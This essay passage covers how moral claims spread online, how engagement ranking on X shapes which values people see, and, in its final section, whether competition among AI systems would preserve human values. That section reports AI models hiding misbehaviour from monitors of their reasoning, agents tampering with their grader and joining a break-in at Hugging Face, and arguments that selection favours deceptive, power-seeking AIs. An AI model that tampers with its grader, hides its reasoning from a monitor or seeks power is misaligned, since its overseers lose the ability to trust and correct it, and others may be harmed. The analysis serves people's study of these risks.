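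Mill wanted people to hear the opposing case from someone who believes it, and sometimes that has to be arranged. Goldman and Cox compare the market for speech with a court, where both sides must address the same jury, and note that the market has nothing like a jury. Mill's example of arranged opposition is the Catholic Church, which he considered the most intolerant of churches. It appointed a devil's advocate to argue against each candidate for sainthood, even though there would have been little demand for that argument among the faithful.

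## What spreads when people share moral and political claims

An argument can only persuade people who see it, and online they often see it because someone else shared it. This sharing is uncoordinated, and its effect on moral opinion depends partly on why people share. In the terms of Price's equation, their reasons help determine a claim's cultural fitness, whether or not the claim is right.

### Why people pass things on

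People can have good reason to pass on a claim they think is probably false. Suppose people in a town hear a rumour that the water is contaminated. Boiling the water takes ten minutes, and drinking contaminated water means a week in bed. A family that gives the rumour a one in a hundred chance of being true should still boil its water and warn the neighbours. The rumour can therefore reach the whole town even if everyone doubts it.

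Novelty helps a message spread too, because people who share fresh news look well informed. Moral emotions such as anger and disgust make people want to show where they stand. Passing on an accusation lets them do so whether or not it is true, and also shows loyalty if the accused belongs to the other side. *Motivation, Attention, and Visual Platform Design* (Yuan and Chang, 2026) cites a 2021 finding by Rathje and colleagues that each word referring to the opposing group increased a post's shares by 67 per cent.

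People also copy those with prestige, both online and offline. *Beyond the "Truth"* (2026), a study of election rumours on the platform Truth Social, describes partisan elites as catalysts in spreading them.

### True and false stories on Twitter

The best-known study of sharing, *The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018), covers Twitter from 2006 to 2017, so its evidence is now historical. It traced about 126,000 chains of retweets, involving some 3 million people, for stories that six fact-checking organisations had investigated. Users were 70 per cent more likely to retweet a false story than a true one, after allowing for differences between the accounts that first posted them. True stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. The people who spread false stories tended to have fewer followers, so prestige doesn't explain the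 difference. Nor do automated accounts, which spread true and false stories about equally.

Novelty may be part of the explanation. The researchers compared the rumours with what about 5,000 users had seen in the previous 60 days, and the false ones differed more. Replies to false stories also expressed more surprise and disgust, while replies to true stories expressed more sadness, joy and trust. This makes sense, because someone who invents a story isn't limited to what happened and can make it as surprising as they like.

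*Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size* (2021) suggests that true and false news spread in much the same way, except that each person who sees a false story is more likely to pass it on.

But fact-checkers choose claims that seem doubtful and important rather than a random sample, so the stories they rate true are mostly ones that somebody suspected of being false. Vosoughi and colleagues tried to correct for this by having three students check another 13,240 chains of retweets about rumours that no fact-checking organisation had covered. False rumours again spread further than true ones.

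But a study that chose its stories differently found the opposite. In *Diffusion of Community Fact-Checked Misinformation on Twitter*, Drolsbach and Pröllochs (2022) studied 15,256 tweets that volunteers had checked in 2021 and early 2022. They estimated that tweets labelled misleading got about 37 per cent fewer retweets than those labelled not misleading. The volunteers tended to pick tweets by influential users, while professional fact-checkers tend to pick rumours that less influential people share. The volunteers also labelled only 872 tweets as not misleading, and people may bother to defend a tweet mainly when it is already famous. *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (2023) found the same pattern in later data, even after allowing for how influential the tweeters were.

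So it is not clear that false claims in general spread better than true ones. Li and Gao (2026) point out in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* that retweet counts also reflect what the platform's ranking algorithm showed people. They compared tweets from the 2024 American election that had drawn the same total number of reactions. Replies made up 33 per cent of the reactions to tweets linking to unreliable sources and 46 per cent for reliable ones. Readers were apparently more likely to react to the unreliable material with a click instead of a written reply.

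### Moral words

Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017), in *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, examined 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. They counted words, such as "hate", that appeared in both a dictionary of moral words and a dictionary of emotional words. Each additional such word was associated with about 20 per cent more retweets. Words that were moral but not emotional made little or no difference. On gun control and climate change, moral-emotional words also did more to spread a tweet among people who shared its author's politics than among people who didn't.

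Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021), in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, applied the same method to six other collections of tweets and found the effect in two. In one of those, it disappeared when they added the original study's controls. They also tested a deliberately absurd theory by counting the letters X, Y and Z in each tweet. Tweets with more of these letters got more retweets in four of the six collections. People don't retweet messages because of these letters, so a correlation in a huge set of tweets is weak evidence about why people share.

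Later work has replicated the effect of moral-emotional words, although it looks smaller. *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks* (Brady, Rathje and colleagues, 2025) repeated the study on 849,266 messages with a preregistered analysis, and found 15 per cent more shares for each such word. Across 27 studies from five laboratories, the combined estimate was 12 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval of 6 to 19). At that rate, a message with two such words would get about 25 per cent more shares than one with none. Preregistration answers the worry that researchers picked whichever method produced an effect, but the result is still a correlation.

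Counting words is also a crude way to find moral content. Cheng, Rice and colleagues (2025) used a language model instead in *Revisiting Moral Contagion Theory in Social Media Data*, a note on work in progress. By this measure, moral content was associated with more retweets in seven of the nine earlier collections of tweets, including the one about #MeToo, the movement against sexual harassment and assault, where Burton and colleagues had found no such increase.

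The effect varies a good deal with the topic and the author. In the 2017 data, positive moral-emotional words nearly doubled the retweets of messages about same-sex marriage, while negative ones reduced them by 13 per cent. For messages about climate change, only negative words increased retweets. *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events*, a study of Chinese social media, found that moral-emotional language spread widely when posts blamed individuals. On questions of governance, the effect weakened or reversed once the researchers accounted for highly active users. Verified accounts gained less from such language than ordinary users.

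Two large studies from 2026 extend this work to video and images, although neither measured sharing. Park, Bin and colleagues, in *Moral Outrage Shapes Commitments Beyond Attention*, examined about 400,000 YouTube videos from Korean and American news channels. In both countries, condemnation in titles and thumbnails was associated with more views and likes, and most strongly with more comments. Yuan and Chang looked at over 3 million posts from the 2024 American election. Moralised posts about abortion and immigration did well on TikTok, while posts about the economy did well on Instagram, including some that treated cryptocurrency regulation as a moral matter. Views depend heavily on what a platform shows people, so this is weaker evidence about what they would choose to share.

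### Sharing without believing

*Misinformation exploits outrage to spread online* (McLoughlin, Brady and colleagues, 2024) combined data on more than a million Facebook links and 44,529 tweets with two experiments. On Twitter, links from unreliable sources had on average 1.86 times the odds of drawing an outraged reply. Different sources may have different audiences, which could explain the gap, but a smaller gap remained when the comparison used only links that the same users had posted.

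In the experiments, Americans saw true and false headlines that provoked either much outrage or little. One group of 730 people said how likely they would be to share each headline, and another group of 745 rated its accuracy. The people judging accuracy rated true headlines as more accurate than false ones, and outrage didn't measurably affect how well they told the two apart. But the people asked about sharing were about as willing to share false headlines as true ones, and more willing to share headlines that provoked more outrage, whether true or false. People seem to share outrageous headlines for reasons other than accuracy, rather than because outrage stops them from noticing what is false.

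On Facebook, people were also more likely to share links without opening them when the links had drawn many angry reactions. The same was true of other emotional reactions, so the effect isn't specific to outrage. McLoughlin and colleagues suggest that people caught sharing a false story can say they only meant that it was "outrageous if true".

The number of shares is therefore a poor measure of what people think, and shared messages are a poor sample of their views. In the 2017 study, users retweeted fewer than a third of the messages, so the most popular ones can have a large effect on the totals. Jay Van Bavel, a psychologist who worked on that study, argues in *Beware the Funhouse Mirror* (2026) that a small number of extreme voices dominate discussion on social media and mislead everyone else about public opinion. Readers make this worse by misjudging posts. Brady, Luo and colleagues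 (2023) found in *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks* that people overestimate how outraged the people posting are, which leads them to think the whole group is more hostile than it is.

A message can also spread widely without changing many minds. *Follow Nudges without Budges* (2025) cites a 2023 study in *Science* that found that resharing spread political news but had no detectable effect on people's beliefs or opinions. Over longer periods, repetition may matter more. *Replicability and generalizability of the repeated exposure effect on moral condemnation* (Orchinik, Bhui and Rand, 2025) replicated an earlier finding that people condemn a falsehood less after seeing it repeatedly. Repeating a false story doesn't make it more acceptable to spread, so in this case people's moral judgment changed without a morally relevant reason.

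### What follows for moral claims

Fact-checkers could sort the Twitter rumours into true and false, but moral claims can't be checked that way. Researchers could instead test whether people endorse on reflection what they shared. They could go back to people a month later, tell them how the accused person replied, and ask whether they would share the post again. They could also switch the parties, asking a Democrat who condemned a Republican to judge a Democrat who did the same thing. This test would also miss a bias that everyone shares, but if most people would disown the post, careful thought does not explain why it spread.

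The factual studies are relevant to moral claims. If people often share headlines without regard to their accuracy, even when they can partly judge it, we shouldn't expect them to filter moral claims carefully, since these are usually harder to judge. False reports can also lead to mistaken moral judgments, because a person who wrongly believes that a nurse hit a patient will condemn the nurse, however sound the moral principle is.

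The studies do not show that bad moral ideas spread better than good ones. False stories may have an advantage because their inventors can make them more surprising than the truth, but there is no obvious reason for mistaken moral principles to be more surprising than correct ones. The idea that slavery was wrong was once new to many people, so a taste for novelty may help correct moral ideas spread as well as mistaken ones.

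People also take harm into account when they share things. *Believability and Harmfulness Shape the Virality of Misleading Social Media Posts* (2023) found that misleading posts spread more when they seemed believable and less when they seemed harmful. This could give better moral claims some advantage, at least when people can see who might get hurt.

### Outrage in a good cause

The strongest evidence in favour of viral outrage is that it has helped justified causes. #MeToo drew attention to harassment that victims often could not safely report to an employer but could post about. A process that ignored moral emotion might have missed what these victims knew.

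Suppose people post 100 accusations against employers, of which 80 are true. If users are equally likely to share true and false accusations, about 80 per cent of the shares will be of true ones. The public learns about many real wrongs, but an accusation that has gone viral is no more likely to be true than one that hasn't. If users are 1.7 times as likely to share the false ones, as in the 2018 study, false accusations get 34 shares for every 80 of true ones, or about 30 per cent of the total. Most shares are still of true accusations, but an accusation that has spread widely is now somewhat less likely to be true than one that hasn't.

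Outrage can help people find wrongs that need investigating, but it can be a bad way to decide who is guilty. Once an accusation is public, a newspaper or an employment tribunal can hear both sides. If nobody hears both sides, someone may lose a job over a false accusation, and the correction may reach fewer people than the accusation did.

Outrage also draws attention to some neglected wrongs more readily than others. In the 2017 tweets, expressions of sadness were associated with about 27 per cent fewer retweets, and the Chinese study suggests that moral language spreads best when there is an individual to blame. A manager who gropes an employee fits this pattern much better than a pension rule that slowly impoverishes widows. The killing of chickens for food fits it very badly, because it happens every day and many of the people who would have to share the story eat chicken.

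## How ranking by engagement selects among values

How often people share a post depends partly on how many people see it, which a ranking system determines on most large platforms. These systems are only partly uncoordinated, since engineers choose the formula, though nobody decides which moral views end up at the top of millions of feeds.

### From a pool of posts to a feed

When someone opens X, the system gathers candidate posts from accounts the person follows and from strangers, then estimates how likely the person is to react to each post in various ways. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports that in April 2023 Twitter, now X, predicted ten kinds of reaction, such as retweeting, replying and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. The system multiplies each probability by a weight,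 adds up the results and shows the posts with the highest totals first. Engineers then retrain it on people's responses so that it predicts later reactions better. Narayanan, in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, describes engagement prediction as the core of the algorithm.

Suppose a ranking system gives a like a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 10. One post thanks the nurses on a hospital ward. The system predicts that 10 per cent of viewers will like it and 1 per cent will reply, so it scores 0.10 + (10 × 0.01) = 0.20. Another post calls nurses greedy for going on strike. The system predicts that 4 per cent will like it and 4 per cent will reply, so it scores 0.04 + (10 × 0.04) = 0.44. The second post ranks higher, although fewer than half as many people approve of it. The thank-you post would rank higher if a reply counted for less than two likes.

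The weights therefore help set a post's cultural fitness, the *w* in Price's equation. A reply adds the same amount to the score whether the person writes "well put" or "you should be ashamed", so people who condemn a post can help it spread. Retraining corrects only errors about how people will react. If twice as many people reply as the system expected, its next prediction will be higher, but a post's unfairness to nurses matters only if it changes how readers react.

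### Which values the feed on X promoted

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied what this kind of ranking did on X in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. In September and October 2024, they recruited 715 American users and measured how much each cared about 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and hedonism, from a list by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. A browser extension collected posts from each person's Following feed, which shows the accounts the person follows, and from the For You feed, which the system ranks. A language model trained on people's judgments then labelled the values each post expressed, so the researchers could see which values made a post from a followed account more likely to reach the For You feed.

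People mostly followed accounts that shared their values. The researchers measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists put the values in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite. The correlation between people's own values and those in posts from the accounts they followed averaged 0.30, but the correlation between their own values and those that ranking amplified was −0.15. The second correlation was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans. When the researchers repeated the study, it was −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans.

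These negative correlations are weak, and the ranking starts with posts from accounts that people chose. Someone's For You feed may therefore still suit their values fairly well, though less well than a random selection from the same accounts.

Posts about following rules, keeping society secure and respecting tradition gained the most from ranking. Posts about caring, being dependable and protecting nature lost out. So did posts expressing what Schwartz calls self-enhancement values, such as power and achievement, which means the feed did not simply favour selfishness.

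Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are the cause. People's values correlated with the posts they liked and reposted (0.22 to 0.41), but hardly at all with the posts they replied to (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans). Code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. At that weight, the post about greedy nurses would score 1.12 and the thank-you post 0.37. A nurse who argues with the first post would then see more posts like it, and might argue with those too.

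The researchers say that this explanation still needs a causal test. The evidence about replies is also thin, because only 6.8 per cent of the 961 reactions they analysed, or about 65 reactions from a sample of 149 people, were replies. X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, has since given the explanation some support, in comments quoted in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). Bier said that predicting replies had been the largest cause of "ragebait", meaning posts that provoke anger, in people's feeds. According to Bier, X had recently given predicted replies to friends' posts 15 times more weight, and this cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. If he is right, the 2024 results no longer describe X's feed, and they depended heavily on a weight that the company could change.

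Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) says the study found that people engage more with content they disagree with. This overstates the finding, because likes and reposts were far more common than replies and went mostly to posts that fitted people's values.

The study also doesn't show that the feed promoted worse values, since people's stated values may be mistaken. Suppose a father who values tradition above everything thinks his daughters shouldn't go to university. A feed that matched his values wouldn't challenge that view. If he argues with a woman who posts about her engineering degree, ranking by replies may show him more of her posts, and one of them might change his mind. Mill wanted people to hear opposing views from those who hold them. But ranking by replies would also show him more posts that merely insulted him, if he replied to them.

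### Whether changing a feed changes minds

Researchers have changed what people see in their feeds to test whether this affects their political attitudes. The results differ, partly because some teams measured opinions on issues and others measured feelings towards the other party.

The largest early studies took place on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election. Researchers working with Meta gave some users a chronological feed in place of the ranked one. This changed how much political content people saw and reduced their use of the platforms, but it had no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes over three months. Showing people less from sources that agreed with them also left attitudes unchanged. However, *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, a criticism later published in *Science*, points out that Facebook made temporary emergency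 changes to its ranking around the election, so the study of feeds may have compared the chronological feed with an unusual version of the ranked one.

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues asked 806 Twitter users for their immediate reactions to the top ten tweets in their ranked feed and the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. The ranked tweets expressed more anger and more hostility to political opponents, and users felt worse about the other side after reading them. Users also said they wanted the political tweets in the ranked feed less than those in the chronological one. This is good evidence that ranking selected tweets people didn't especially want, but it doesn't show that the bad feeling lasted.

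For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed the feeds of 1,256 X users for a week before that year's election. They used a language model to identify posts that combined several hostile or antidemocratic attitudes, such as support for partisan violence. Before the change, these posts made up about a tenth of the average feed. People who saw fewer of them rated the other party 2.1 degrees warmer, on a scale from 0 to 100, than people whose feeds stayed the same. In a parallel experiment, people who saw more of them rated it 2.5 degrees colder. Anger and sadness also changed while people were scrolling, but the researchers found no effect on emotions in the survey afterwards.

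*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 4,965 American users to X's ranked feed or its chronological one for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. The results depended on which feed people had used before. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one made opinions on policy priorities and current events more conservative by about 0.12 standard deviations. For example, 25 per cent of those who switched thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20 per cent of those who didn't. Neither group's feelings towards the parties changed measurably.

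Switching the ranked feed off had no such effect. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because people had followed conservative activists whom the ranked feed showed them, and kept following them afterwards. That could also help explain the Facebook result, since those users had seen a ranked feed for years before losing it. But only about a quarter of the X users had been using the chronological feed, and people who choose it may respond differently from other users.

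The feed a researcher assigns, like a pay scheme in Chen and Reinhart's experiment, has no bearing on whether an investigation is justified. The change in people's opinions might still have been an improvement if the ranked feed gave them better information about the investigations. But this is less likely because the feed showed 58 per cent fewer posts from news organisations and 27 per cent more from political activists.

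### What people learn to post

All these experiments study readers. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that people who post also learn from ranking which posts will spread, and that this gradually changes what is available to read. On this view, ranking could do serious damage even if a few weeks of it changed no reader's mind. Kevin Munger, a political scientist, argues on the blog *Never Met a Science* that audience feedback to producers is by far the largest effect of social media.

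A trial on readers won't measure how ranking changes what people write, because everyone in it reads posts from the same pool. Suppose that 20 per cent of posts were hostile before a platform began ranking by engagement. Writers notice that hostile posts do well and write more of them, until 40 per cent are hostile. Ranking then raises the share in a typical feed to 50 per cent. Researchers who give some users a chronological feed will reduce the share those users see from 50 to 40 per cent. They will measure the effect of those 10 percentage points, although ranking has added 30.

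Newspapers seem to adapt their headlines to ranking by engagement. American papers' headlines have been more partisan and more negative online than in print. After Facebook announced in July 2022 that it had reduced political content in its feeds, the online headlines moved back toward the print ones in slant, though the difference in negativity stayed the same.

Clementson's argument explains why short trials can't settle the matter, but it doesn't include an estimate of the effect they miss. Writers also have reasons besides engagement for what they post. A hospital that writes hostile posts may lose patients even if it gets more replies. To measure the effect on writers, researchers would have to change the ranking for a whole community, so that its members both read a different feed and wrote for a different audience.

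### Is this accelerated selection on human values?

The phrase "accelerated selection on human values" is accurate at least about the speed. Selection by conquest in New Guinea took centuries, whereas a feed can rank posts again every time someone opens the app. If each round of selection among the villages in the dry valley took 25 years, ten rounds would take 250 years, while ten daily rounds between two kinds of post competing on the same terms would take ten days.

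But after those ten days, only the mix of posts would have changed. Posts vary, the ranking system shows some of them to more people, and writers imitate the ones that do well, so posts and styles of posting undergo selection. But people's values would change only if readers adopted the values in the posts and kept them. A nurse who replies angrily to a post calling nurses greedy helps spread it even though she rejects its claim.

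There is little evidence about this last step. Gauthier and colleagues found that people's opinions about current issues changed, but their values may not have. Someone can become more worried about crime without valuing security more. None of the feed experiments showed a lasting change in what people value. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) describes recommendation systems as gatekeepers of culture, but lists their effect on how norms form as a question for future research.

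Feeds may still change people's values. If values form mainly in childhood, a six-month trial with adults would miss most of the change. Current evidence supports the claim that feeds speed up selection on what people read and write, but a resulting change in their values is only a possibility.

### Ranking by something else

Engineers could also rank posts by what people say they want to see instead of by engagement. Milli and colleagues used survey answers to build each person a third feed from the roughly 20 tweets that person had rated. It contained less anger and less partisan content than the engagement-ranked feed, mainly because it had fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. People who say they dislike hostility may mean only hostility towards their own side. However, the pool of tweets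 was small and half of it came from the engagement-ranked feed, so it may have contained few civil tweets from the other side.

What people want in the moment may also differ from what they would ideally want. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* gives the example of a woman who is tempted by a sensational opinion piece but would ideally read even-handed reporting. In the experiment, people clicked less on recommendations based on their ideal preferences and enjoyed them less, but they felt better off afterwards and were more willing to pay for the service.

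Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, go further and rank posts by the values users say they hold. This would address the mismatch on X directly, but it would also suit the father who doesn't want his daughters to go to university. Epstein told 404 Media that "value echo chambers" were a real danger, but guessed that many people care about seeing diverse posts.

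Other designs rank posts by agreement between groups. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings with 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 election. One replaced political posts with others that a language model predicted both the average Republican and the average Democrat would find valuable. Another promoted posts that showed qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and demoted insults and outrage. Taken together, the five rankings reduced hostility between the parties by about 0.03 standard deviations, which included narrowing the gap in warmth towards the two parties by 1.5 degrees. They had no detectable effect on empathy for the other side, knowledge of the news or support for partisan violence.

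The effect is very small, though the researchers could change feeds only on desktop computers and could not change what people posted. Of the five rankings, the one that demoted insults and outrage and one that added news from reliable sources each measurably reduced polarisation on their own, but the ranking by cross-party approval did not.

Two other experiments from 2026 give more encouraging results. Northwestern University's *Researchers found that diversifying social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* describes an eight-week trial with 2,000 users of Bluesky, a platform that lets outsiders build feeds. People with a chronological or deliberately diversified feed saw less contentious content than people with an engagement-based one, and still had a positive experience. In the University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users*, Jason Burton reports that alternative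 rankings led to more accurate and less polarised beliefs than ranking by engagement did.

Platforms may worry that such changes will drive users away. The evidence so far suggests that the effect on use is small and could be positive or negative. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in how much people used X. In the six-month trial, people spent about 20 seconds a day less on Facebook and about 20 seconds a day more on X.

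A feed that reduces hostility may help people listen to one another, but agreement between groups is a poor test of a moral claim if the people harmed belong to neither group. In 1840, both main American parties relied on slaveholders' votes. A feed that ranked posts by approval from both parties would have shown few people the case for abolition.

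## Whether competition among AI systems would preserve human values

A feed selects among posts, but competition among AI systems could select among whole ways of organising a society if those systems come to run companies, advise governments and write much of what people read. The systems that win resources and influence will spread, along with the traits that helped them win, and some traits people value may put a system at a disadvantage. An AI system that keeps promises when nobody would notice a breach, or that spends money on looking after the old, may lose ground to one that does neither. In Price's equation, this would be a negative covariance between fitness and goodness.

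This worry is mainly about whether human values will keep their influence, not about jobs. Suppose AI systems can do nearly all work more cheaply than people can. A retired nurse may still own an AI agent that invests her savings and pays for her garden. Her labour has no market value, but her values still decide where some of the money goes. This will continue only if agents that serve values like hers can compete with other agents.

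### When agreement helps and when it doesn't

Some competition leaves every competitor worse off. Suppose two AI companies would each like to spend three months testing a new model. Each cuts the tests to one month to get ahead of the other, and because both do it, neither gets ahead. Both would be better off with an agreement to test for three months, just as Chinese parents were better off with a pledge against footbinding. The agreement may be hard to reach or enforce, but neither company wants it to fail.

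A harder problem arises if good values are a handicap in themselves. People who doubt that they are can appeal to the strategy-stealing assumption, named by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Roughly, it holds that agents with good values can copy whatever strategies work for others, so their values put them at no disadvantage. For example, an investor who wants to fund orphanages and one who wants to collect sports cars can run equally ruthless companies and differ only in how they finally spend the money.

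The assumption can fail if a rival only ever wants to spend its money on growth. Some writers on the far future call such agents "locusts". Suppose an orphanage fund and a locust start out equally rich and can each earn 10 per cent a year. The locust reinvests everything. The fund spends 5 per cent of its income on children, so it grows by 9.5 per cent a year. After 100 years the locust is about 1.6 times as rich as the fund, and after 500 years it is nearly ten times as rich.

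The fund could copy the locust and spend nothing until the race is over, but then no child would get a bed for 500 years, and the race might not end even then. A car collector would agree that both sides should spend a twentieth of their income, because the collector wants to buy cars, but a locust would gain nothing from that agreement. It might accept limits to avoid a war it expected to lose, but only while the others were stronger.

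Even if the fund falls behind, it still grows, and after 500 years it could house far more orphans than it could at the start. It is in danger only if the locust can seize its property or outbid it for things it needs. So a lot depends on whether defence takes fewer resources than attack, and nobody knows whether it would in a conflict between advanced AI systems.

Human values can also handicap an agent in more ordinary ways. An agent that refuses to lie will lose some sales to one that is willing to. A group that protects people has to keep their air breathable and their food safe, and its enemies can threaten both. The winning strategy might also be cruel, and a group that copied it would give up the values it was competing to protect.

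### Competition also produced kindness

One reason for optimism is that human values evolved under fierce competition, which made people kind as well as aggressive. Individuals who helped each other could beat those who fought alone, so people came to feel affection for their friends and anger at cheats. Rules against theft and murder pass on what earlier generations learned about keeping a group together. Many other species have also evolved to cooperate, which suggests that competing AI systems might develop something similar.

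Competition doesn't have to produce a single dominant type. A great many species of plankton coexist, even though they compete intensely in an ocean that is much the same everywhere. One reason is that when a species becomes common, others gain by specialising against it.

But cooperation evolves only under certain conditions. The competitors need roughly equal power, so that several of them can restrain a bully. They must be able to gain from trade, communicate, meet again and remember who cheated. Cheating also has to be possible, or there would be no need for norms against it. Finally, working out case by case whether cheating pays has to take too much effort, because otherwise a general rule against stealing would have no use.

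An imbalance of power can make cheating more profitable than honesty. Suppose two AI-run firms trade every month and each gains 3 if both are honest. A firm that cheats gains 5 that month, but its partner never cooperates again, so the cheating firm gains only 1 in each later month. If δ is the probability that they will still be in business together next month, honesty is worth 3/(1 − δ) in total and cheating is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Honesty is therefore at least as profitable as cheating if δ is at least 50 per cent. If the partner is so weak that the cheating firm still gains 2.9 a month without its cooperation, δ must be at least about 95 per cent.

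AI systems would probably meet some of these conditions. They can keep complete records of past dealings and communicate quickly. Equal power is less certain, although even the strongest system might not be stronger than all its rivals combined. Other conditions might fail because AI systems were too good at cooperating. Systems don't need to trust each other if they can inspect each other's workings, or to bargain if they can merge. A system with enough computing power might also calculate every time whether cheating would benefit it, and perhaps never find that it would. The result could be a peaceful civilisation with little that we would recognise as honour or kindness.

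People would be in a weaker position than any of these systems. Even if AI systems met every condition among themselves, this would give them a reason to treat people fairly only while people had something useful to withhold. In the example, the weak partner's cooperation is worth 0.1 a month to the strong one, and human cooperation might one day be worth less. Kindness can extend to those who cannot return it, but this is not much of a guarantee, since many people who are kind to animals they could easily mistreat also eat chicken.

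### Wild animals or domesticated ones

Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs Over Humans* that AI systems are already undergoing natural selection. Boudry (2025), in *The Selfish Machine*, sets out the argument using the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: AI systems vary, new models inherit traits from older ones, and some lines survive in the market while others don't. Hendrycks expects companies and governments to hand more and more decisions to the most effective agents to keep up with rivals doing the same. He thinks these agents will tend to be deceptive and power-seeking, with weak moral constraints.

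In a reply written with the philosopher Simon Friederich, Boudry agrees that AI systems meet the three conditions but denies that this will make them selfish. Dogs meet them too, and most dogs are friendly because breeders don't let aggressive ones reproduce. Biologists call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction, and people similarly still decide which AI systems to develop and release. Customers want systems that are safe and helpful, and even a hostile government has no use for a weapon that might attack it. Airlines also compete hard, and flying has become much safer because passengers avoid airlines that crash.

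This shows that selection does not have to favour selfishness, but it is a weaker reason to expect good values. A breeder can select only for traits that show, as Darwin noted in a passage that Boudry quotes: "Man can act only on external and visible characters". AI developers have the same problem. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) cites a study that penalised AI models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models hid the misbehaviour instead of giving it up.

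The airline example also works because the customers are on the plane and share the risk of a crash. If a landlord's AI system finds clever ways to evict tenants, the landlord will be satisfied with it. Domestication serves the owner, so it protects other people only if the owner cares about them or the law makes the owner take them into account.

Boudry accepts that a truly Darwinian contest between superintelligent systems could be dangerous. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether people will keep control of AI's reproduction. They might lose it without wanting to. A company that checks every decision its AI makes may lose business to one that doesn't, just as a rug maker who refused to employ children lost business to one who hired them.

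Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, supports Boudry's side for a different reason. Living things have values because they have to keep themselves alive. Language models produce text for people and get their goals from users, so in Heylighen's view they have no drive to survive, dominate or compete for resources. They also pick up human values from their training text.

But selection can act on systems that have no drive to survive, because a kind of system that gets copied more than others becomes more common, whatever its goals are. Harmful behaviour also does not seem to require an evolved instinct. Lo and Zhao mention a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI in which about 1,200 AI agents spent much of their effort trying to understand, fool or tamper with the system that graded them. About 700 of them took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

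### Helping people as insurance

Lo and Zhao use a mathematical model to show how selection could favour AI systems that help people, even if helping uses up some of their resources. The model follows lineages of AI instances that share weights and infrastructure. Each instance either spends a fraction *c* of its resources on a service to people, which Lo and Zhao call alignment, or spends everything on copying itself. In a normal training cycle, the instances that help people make fewer copies. But with probability *p*, a failure such as a flaw in the shared weights affects the whole lineage at once, and people decide which instances to restore.

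Suppose people restore only the helpers and no instance can restore itself. If a share *f* of the lineage helps, its growth is proportional to 1 − *cf* in a normal cycle and to *f* after a failure. Growth compounds, so the lineage that wins in the long run is the one with the highest average logarithm of growth. Leaving out terms that don't depend on *f*, this average is

p log f + (1 − p) log(1 − cf)

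It is highest when *f* = *p*/*c*. For example, if failures happen in 2 per cent of cycles and helping uses 5 per cent of an instance's resources, the winning lineage has 40 per cent helpers and gives up 2 per cent of its output in normal cycles. A lineage without helpers grows faster until the first failure, which wipes it out.

People also make mistakes, and AI systems may learn to recover on their own. Let *s* be the probability that people restore a helper and 1 − *s* the probability that they restore an instance that didn't help. Let *a* be the lineage's own capacity to recover, divided by people's capacity to restore it. The winning share of helpers is then

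f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s + a)/(2s − 1)

or zero if this is negative. With the same costs and risks as before, and no self-recovery, 90 per cent accuracy reduces the share from 40 to about 28 per cent. Below about 78 per cent accuracy, there are no helpers at all. If people are 90 per cent accurate but the lineage can do a fifth as much to restore itself as people can, only about 3 per cent of instances help.

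People can do better by rewarding helpers in normal times as well. At 90 per cent accuracy, a reward worth 6.25 per cent of an instance's normal output would make up for what the instance gives up by helping, and selection would then favour a lineage in which every instance helps. If AI services make people richer and people then support all AI systems equally, that support doesn't favour helping, because lineages that never helped gain as much as those that did.

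The model makes some large assumptions. One is that the instances in a lineage act independently, although they share the same weights. If they all act alike, a mix of helping and not helping can no longer protect the lineage, and selection favours either all helping or none. Another is that people will stay willing to judge AI systems. That may not last, because judging takes effort and everybody shares the benefit, so each person has a reason to leave it to others. People's capacity to restore AI systems is also limited, so they can restore a smaller share as the population grows.

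Helping may also persist among AI systems but be too rare to benefit people overall. In the model, instances that help make the human population grow faster, and the others make it grow more slowly. If a helper and a non-helper have equally strong effects, AI is good for people on balance only when more than half the instances help. With 40 per cent helpers, the human population could shrink once AI systems greatly outnumbered people. However, AI doesn't drive people to extinction in the model if AI systems need human help to recover from failures, because a shrinking human population then leaves the AI population more exposed to them.

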